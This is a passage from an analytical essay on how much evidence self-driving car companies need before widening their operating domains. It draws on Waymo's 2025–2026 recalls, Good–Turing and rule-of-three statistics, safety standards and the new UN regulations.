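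Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures a month and wrongly enters 1% of them, or ten. If the operator knows about 90% of the closures in advance and avoids those, the expected number of wrong entries falls to one a month, but the software is still as likely to fail at each remaining closure. If the operator bans freeway driving, the expected number of wrong entries on freeways is zero.

Banning all freeway rides disrupts service more than a narrower ban would. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and quotes Koopman's view that losing them would mainly hurt airport trips. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can still record closures and test new software there.

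California will keep Waymo's robotaxis off freeways until the company demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. It is a statistical question how many successful encounters would be enough.

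### What the filings leave out

None of the six filings discloses what was in Waymo's training data. In each, the "Description of the cause" field is blank or marked "not reported". Any claim that a hazard was out-of-distribution is therefore an inference. A towed pickup could have appeared in thousands of training scenes and still have caused an error in the prediction software. A construction zone could be common in the data but rare at freeway speed.

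The school-bus recall covers only software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, because Waymo could identify the update that introduced the fault. The other five recalls reach back to March 2022. The longer range suggests that in those cases the cars eventually met something the software had never handled reliably, rather than that a single update had damaged a skill it once had. This is weak evidence, since a company may choose a broad range of dates simply to be sure of including every affected car.

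The evidence that the freeway-closure incidents resulted from a widened operating scope is also incomplete. They followed the launch of public service, as that explanation would predict, but the first six happened in Phoenix, where Waymo had been testing on freeways since 2024, so the roads were not new. Those tests may have included few closures, or, as Koopman suggests, a later software change may have caused the errors. Deciding between these explanations would require Waymo's test records.

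### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers, and the recalls don't refute this. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates. Separate analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also supported the claim that the cars are safer.

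By May 2026 the figures covered 170 million driverless miles. Two *Los Angeles Times* reports give Waymo a 13-fold advantage over human drivers, but one applies it to all injury collisions and the other to crashes involving pedestrians. The second is probably right, since 92% fewer crashes means about one-thirteenth as many. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

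These averages are a poor guide to risk on a newly added type of road. If 2% of a fleet's miles are on freeways and it crashes three times as often per mile there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate is only 4% higher than it would be without the extra freeway risk. Normal variation could easily hide that difference. Crash counts also exclude near misses. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn entries into closed freeway lanes caused a collision, so even a complete record of its crashes would not include them.

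## How much evidence a wider scope needs

Waymo has to show California that its cars can handle construction zones before they can return to the state's freeways. However many zones the cars pass safely, the next one may contain something new. Statisticians can estimate how often new things will turn up, though they can't predict what those things will be. They can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that hasn't failed yet. Both calculations apply only to the kind of driving that produced the observations.

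### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Suppose a company records every object its cars encounter and sorts the objects into types, such as hatchback, mattress and llama. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that are not in the record, or the chance that the next object will be of a type the company has never recorded. I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If the record contains $n$ encounters and $N_1$ types that occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

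$$M \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To derive it, let $p_i$ be the probability that an encounter is of type $i$. If encounters are independent, type $i$ is absent from all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

Type $i$ occurs exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, because its one appearance could be any of the $n$ encounters. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

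$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}].$$

This is the expected missing mass of a record one encounter shorter, which is almost the same as that of the full record when $n$ is large. Intuitively, if the company removes one encounter at random, its type is new to the rest of the record only if that type occurred once, which has probability $N_1/n$.

In an invented example, a company has recorded 1,000,000 encounters, and 200 types occur exactly once. The missing mass is about 0.0002, so one encounter in 5,000 should involve an unrecorded type. The company then adds a new area, which will make up 20% of its driving. It records 10,000 encounters there, including 20 types that occur once in the new area and never in the old record. The missing mass for the new area is 20/10,000, or 0.002. If both areas produce the same number of encounters per kilometre, the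 figure for the whole fleet is

$$0.8 \times 0.0002 + 0.2 \times 0.002 = 0.00056,$$

which is 2.8 times the old one. The new area has a fifth of the driving but produces 71% of the encounters with unrecorded types.

The old record alone can't be used to estimate how often new types appear in the new area, because it would be the same whether they were absent or common there. Merging the two records gives 220 single sightings in 1,010,000 encounters, or 0.00022. This estimate is too low because the new area makes up 1% of the merged record but 20% of future driving.

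The new figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 types. By a rough calculation, a count of 20 is compatible with a true average between 12 and 31, which puts the missing mass between 0.0012 and 0.0031. Even the low end of that range is six times the old figure.

A company can easily get the count wrong. If it counts video frames instead of encounters, a llama that is in view for three seconds appears dozens of times, so almost nothing occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to nearly zero. Counting the same mattress again for each car that passes it causes a similar error. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides the types, since recording dogs by breed produces more single sightings than recording them all as "dog". Finally, a record based on detector output would leave out many of the objects that matter most, since detectors missed most of the unusual objects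 in the CODA test. Having people review a random sample of the footage would be better.

### Limiting the failure rate when nothing has failed

Good–Turing counts harmless and dangerous objects alike. A company also needs to know how often its system fails. If failures occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of none in $T$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A rate that makes this probability less than 5% would make a failure-free record surprising, so statisticians rule out such rates with 95% confidence. The highest remaining rate satisfies $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$, which gives

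$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

By the rule of three, if a fleet has no failures in 1,000,000 km, its failure rate is at most 3 per million km with 95% confidence. If it has none in 50,000 km of a new area, the limit there is 60 per million km. The new area may be just as safe, but the company has only a twentieth as much evidence for it.

The two failure-free records don't rule out a rate of zero in the old area and 60 per million km in the new one, so with 20% of its driving in the new area, the fleet could have an overall rate of up to 12 per million km. Nearly all further evidence should therefore come from the new area. One failure in those 50,000 km would change the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and raise the limit there from 60 to 95 per million km.

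The rule also shows why driving alone can't verify the strictest targets. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. The corresponding limit for a key aircraft component is ten times stricter. Showing that a vehicle meets the road limit would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 20 hours a day would need about ten years, and the company would replace the software many times before then.

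More frequent warning signs provide information sooner. An October 2026 European Commission presentation, listed on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a test of such indicators on an American collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and the estimated time to collision with one of 83%. But the cars in that collection had human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a perfect distance and then enters a closed lane would look safe on both measures until it was too late.

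To combine the two estimates, suppose cars in the invented example have one encounter per kilometre. In the new area, they would meet 2,000 objects of unrecorded types every million km. To cause no more than 3 failures over that distance, they could fail on at most 0.15% of those objects, compared with 1.5% in the old area. The runway monitors missed about half of their detector's errors, so a monitor of that quality would be enough only if the vast majority of new objects were harmless anyway.

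### When old evidence carries over

A company can reuse old evidence in a new area if everything the result depends on has stayed the same. For example, braking distances measured on dry asphalt should hold in any city with similar asphalt, provided the car and its tyres haven't changed. A detector's measured accuracy at drawing boxes around cars may not hold, as the move from Germany to the United States showed.

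Engineers can often make the argument one condition at a time, reweighting old failure rates as they would old test images. Suppose a company starts driving until midnight instead of 10 pm on the same streets. Its record already includes night driving, so it can mostly just give night a larger weight. It would still have to check for differences between 10 pm and midnight, such as more drunk pedestrians. Reweighting can't supply a failure rate for a condition missing from the record.

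Statisticians sometimes deal with partial similarity by counting each old observation as a fraction of a new one. Here is how this weighting affects the limit for the new area after 1,000,000 km in the old area and 50,000 km in the new one, with no failures in either.

| Value of one old kilometre | Equivalent distance in the new area | Upper limit on failures per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050,000 km | 2.9 |
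| 0.1 | 150,000 km | 20 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 km | 50 |
| 0 | 50,000 km | 60 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the fraction, which no formula supplies. A company can get a favourable result by choosing a high fraction, so it should justify its choice with data from the new area. In the example, the old missing mass implied about 2 encounters with unrecorded types among the first 10,000, but the company found at least 20, which is a good reason to choose a low fraction.

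A software update can also make old evidence less relevant. Waymo's school-bus fault began with an update, so kilometres driven with earlier software were weak evidence of how the new version would behave near a school bus.

The same question arises in official guidance. In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed changing United Nations guidance on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The change would expand the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows" to cover traffic density and types of dynamic element, which include other road users. A new city with auto-rickshaws would not satisfy the longer phrase if the original city had none, even if traffic moved the same way in both.

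### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that companies may be unable to make self-driving cars safe enough by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. This can work if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble, because fixing them removes most of the risk. It may not work if the distribution is heavy-tailed, with a huge number of kinds that are each extremely rare but add up to a substantial risk.

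Suppose a fleet meets one surprise per million km and permanently fixes each kind after seeing it once. These are the expected results after 100 million km in two invented worlds.

| | 20 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 20 million km | Once in 100 billion km |
| Kinds fixed | Almost all 20 | About 100 |
| New surprises per million km | 0.007 | 0.999 |

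In the world with 100,000 kinds, the company has fixed about 100 problems and is hardly any safer. It could tell this from its record, because nearly all of the roughly 100 kinds recorded would have occurred exactly once. In the other world, the average number of kinds that occurred exactly once would be less than one.

Real distributions probably fall between these extremes. A common model assumes that the number of types with a probability above $x$ grows in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The missing mass then shrinks in proportion to $n^{\alpha-1}$. In the earlier example, the company wants to reduce the new area's missing mass from 0.002 to the old area's 0.0002. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it needs 100 times as many encounters, a million in total. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, it needs 100,000 times as many, a billion in total. With a large record, the company can estimate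 $\alpha$ from the share of recorded types that occur only once.

Some evidence suggests that driving behavior follows a heavy-tailed distribution. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fitted such a distribution to data on human and automated driving from several continents. The model also fitted rare, dangerous events, and the crash rates it produced in simulation agreed with real statistics. But the study is about how vehicles behave in traffic, so it doesn't show how many kinds of unusual object exist.

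Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares training data to a million lottery tickets. The tickets would almost certainly include small prizes but no grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million. If none of them won the grand prize, the rule of three would show only that the chance of a ticket winning it is below 3 in a million. That upper limit is about 900 times the true chance.

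Many of Koopman's examples are new combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian waiting to cross rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, the car stops and then continues when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. Local customs add more cases. In Pittsburgh, residents use chairs to reserve parking spaces, and some drivers turn left in front of oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green. Every new city can therefore bring its own rare situations, even if its roads look ordinary.

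Koopman defines an edge case as anything with too little training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake an automated car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. The second claim is too broad to be useful for finding causes, because even the fault introduced by Waymo's school-bus update would count as a lack of training.

He thinks it will easily take a decade to handle enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if companies can do it at all. This is an expert's judgement and doesn't follow from the heavy-tail argument alone. Better class-free obstacle detection, for example, could reduce the risk from thousands of rare types at once. But the argument does show that a long list of fixed problems isn't enough evidence of safety. A company also has to show that new kinds of problem are appearing less often.

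### Whether a test sample can be representative

Both formulas assume that the observations are a random sample of future driving, so Goldman and Tsotsos's objection that test images are rarely such a sample applies here too. They add that even a billion images would be a tiny fraction of a population of 10<sup>20</sup>.

The fraction is the weakest part of their argument. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not on the size of the population. A random sample of 1,000 voters is about equally informative in a country of 5 million and one of 300 million. The main difficulty is making the sample random, and their argument about that is much stronger.

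Quota sampling, the usual way to build an image dataset, is reliable only if the choice within each category is fairly random and the size of each category comes from a reliable outside source. In a survey, people who never answer must also resemble those who do. For cars, this means that the streets test drivers avoid must resemble the streets they use, which is unlikely if drivers avoid a street because it floods or has a chaotic market.

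A record of all the driving in an existing service is much closer to a random sample than a collection of photographs from the web is, but it covers only the routes, hours and weather in which the company chose to operate. This limit matters least when the company wants to continue the service unchanged and most when it wants to expand. A trial in the new area helps most if a computer chooses the streets and times at random, within limits that safety drivers can handle.

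Goldman and Tsotsos recommend studying how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on measures such as accuracy. This could show that a detector recognises ships by the water around them. But even if the decision process looks sensible, engineers still don't know how often it fails in a new city, so the company needs the trial as well.

### What the standards ask for

Several technical standards cover parts of the problem. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

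| Document | Published | Main relevance to a wider scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2019, revised 2022 | Hazards that arise without any equipment fault |
| ISO 34503 | 2023 | How to describe an operational design domain (ODD) |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its data |
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | The safety case for an autonomous product |
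| EASA's machine-learning guidance | 2021, second issue 2024 | Evidence that a learned aviation component suits its ODD |

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known to the developers and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires them to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires field monitoring to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks. Moving to a new area adds unknown scenarios, so the old estimate no longer covers the whole service. Good–Turing could help with a new estimate, but it gives the total probability of all unrecorded types, so developers would still have to estimate what share is hazardous.

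ISO 34503 gives developers a common way to write down an ODD, using a list of attributes from the British specification BSI PAS 1883. *OpenODD*, from the automotive testing standards association ASAM, proposes a format that computers can read. The format is intended partly for comparing two versions of an ODD and listing the test scenarios that the change adds or removes.

ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be complete, so it matters how the software treats an attribute that nobody mentioned. A permissive description places anything the developers haven't excluded inside the ODD, while a restrictive one places anything they haven't included outside it. If nobody thought about floods, a permissive ODD allows the car to drive into one. A restrictive ODD excludes floods only if flooding is on the underlying list of attributes, because the exclusion applies only to attributes on that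 list.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each claim. Hodge and colleagues explain that these claims apply only within the defined ODD, and that a company must maintain the safety case for as long as the system operates. A company that adds freeways therefore has to find every claim that depended on lower speeds. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned components and their data. It is a publicly available specification, a type of guidance that ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

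Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* counts 72 objectives in EASA's publications on approving learned components in aviation. Kaakai and colleagues point out that road standards can't simply replace these objectives, because aviation has different regulators, stricter assurance requirements and its own established engineering practices.

None of these documents sets a universal number of kilometres or images that is enough to show a wider scope is safe. That is reasonable, since an airport shuttle and a freeway taxi need different amounts of evidence. But the company is then left to propose how much is enough, and an assessor has to be able to challenge that proposal.

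### Government rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, countries adopted the draft United Nations rules on automated driving, with the same requirements under two treaties, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles that Regulation 185 covers.

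According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, a vehicle approved in one country participating in the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for this mutual recognition.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early November 2026. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, gave a date about one month after adoption. January is more likely for Regulation 185, because new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries.

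The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show through simulation, test tracks and real roads that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report performance after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the safety case must cover the whole driving task.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN meeting in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits unforeseen objects, since a regulator can't write a test for something nobody has thought of. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence about a new city.

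Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance that was due for another review in September. A new workshop on implementation first met on 15 October. That month, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause in end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions. The Netherlands proposed controlling learned software through the company's management processes so that each model update would not need a new approval. These are proposals, and the working groups have planned meetings for 2027. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on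 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

The European Union supported the UN rules and has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, which it plans to keep open for a year. The proposed topics include work zones, remote assistance and safety cases, all of which were relevant to Waymo's recalls. China told the UN working group that it was preparing a national regulation with additional and more detailed provisions.

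### Managing an extension

Companies can limit both the work and the risk of expanding, but few published measurements show how well their methods succeed.

**Change-impact analysis.** A company that adds snow to its ODD has to find every safety document based on the assumption of no snow. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a way to automate this search. Engineers first build a model of the operating environment and link each hazard and safety requirement to the parts of the environment it depends on. When they change the ODD, an algorithm follows these links and lists the requirements that need attention.

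Engineers can also use the method to compare very different environments through general concepts. Warehouse workers and pedestrians both count as "humans at risk", so if they move a delivery robot from a warehouse to a public road, engineers can find the requirements that protect people in both places. They would still have to check whether those requirements are strict enough for the road.

Fraunhofer IESE reports using its approach in industrial projects on automated driving and mobile robots. It doesn't give figures for the time saved or how many affected requirements the algorithm missed. The algorithm can follow only links that someone created. If no engineer had linked the detector's accuracy to the length of local cars, the algorithm would not have flagged the move from Germany to the United States.

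Rabe proposes linking each condition in the ODD to the images that show it. Engineers describe the ODD in words, divide it into attributes such as road type and weather, and turn these into a list of scenarios. They then match existing data to the scenarios, remove data they don't need and collect more where there are gaps. They also check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data are distributed without bias.

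The number of combinations grows quickly. Four road types, five kinds of weather, three light levels and six kinds of road user make 360. Adding snow as a sixth kind of weather creates 72 more. If each needs 1,000 images, the company has to find 72,000 new ones. Many will be hard to get, such as those of cyclists on a snowy motorway. Engineers would remove combinations that can't plausibly occur.

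Kaakai and colleagues also require correct behaviour at the limits of the ODD. Ten measurable conditions, each with a minimum and a maximum, can give 1,024 combinations of limits. Raising a single maximum, such as the maximum speed, changes half of them. Errors in the data can also make a record from outside the ODD look normal. In one example from Kaakai and colleagues, an altitude of 20,000 feet becomes 2,000 feet.

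Rabe claims in the abstract that the process can greatly reduce a dataset while preserving performance, but leaves tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes to future work. Removing data could also do harm, because data from outside the new conditions can still be useful, as Eskandar found with clear-weather data.

**Staged release.** A company can begin with trained drivers in the cars, then carry employees, and then open the service to a limited number of passengers. The rule of three suggests how fast to expand. After $T$ kilometres without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as $3/T$ per kilometre, at 95% confidence. If the next stage adds another $T$ kilometres, the company should expect at most about three failures in that stage. Doubling the total distance at each stage keeps this limit constant. Starting from 50,000 km, the company would pass 1,000,000 km in the fifth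 doubling.

Three failures may be acceptable if a failure means an awkward stop, but not if it means hitting a pedestrian. In the second case, the company would need safety drivers or lower speeds until it had much more evidence. It also has to decide in advance which events will make it stop widening the operating scope, because a business under pressure can explain away almost any single failure.

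Expanding in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can harm, but it doesn't ensure that the company finds the fault early. Waymo tested on freeways long before it carried the public there, and it still had to withdraw from them. No published comparison shows how many more failures a faster expansion would have caused.

Training on data from the new area has the best published evidence. In Wang and colleagues' study, ten labelled scenes from the new country closed about four fifths of the performance gap for lidar car detectors. The detectors had a label for every car, so the result shows that a small sample can correct a common difference, but not that ten scenes would reveal many rare objects.

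Companies also collect failures from the road and retrain their models on similar scenes. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use generative AI to identify rare failures and help resolve them. This is the company's own account of its product, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test on new failures would be.

Koopman warns that such retraining may not work. He cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes it harder to work out which data will correct a faulty behavior.

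Even successful retraining on recorded objects doesn't reduce the missing mass. Suppose the company in the earlier example trains its model to handle all 20 types that occurred once in the new area. The chance that the next object there is of an unrecorded type is still about 0.002, because those 20 types were already in the record. The retrained model may also handle unrecorded types better, but the company has to test this on objects it left out of the training data. It should also repeat its old tests, since an update can break something that used to work.

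Koopman considers remote staff essential for situations the software can't handle. The car has to detect when it needs help and request it, and staff need enough information, time and control to resolve the problem. Staff will make mistakes that the car can't correct, as when an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

The missing mass gives a rough idea of how many staff are needed to answer the cars' requests for help. In the invented example, 100 cars each covering 30 km an hour would meet about six objects of unrecorded types every hour in the new area, and fewer than one in the old area. A few people could answer six separate requests an hour, but a power cut that switched off the traffic lights could cause all 100 cars to send requests at once.
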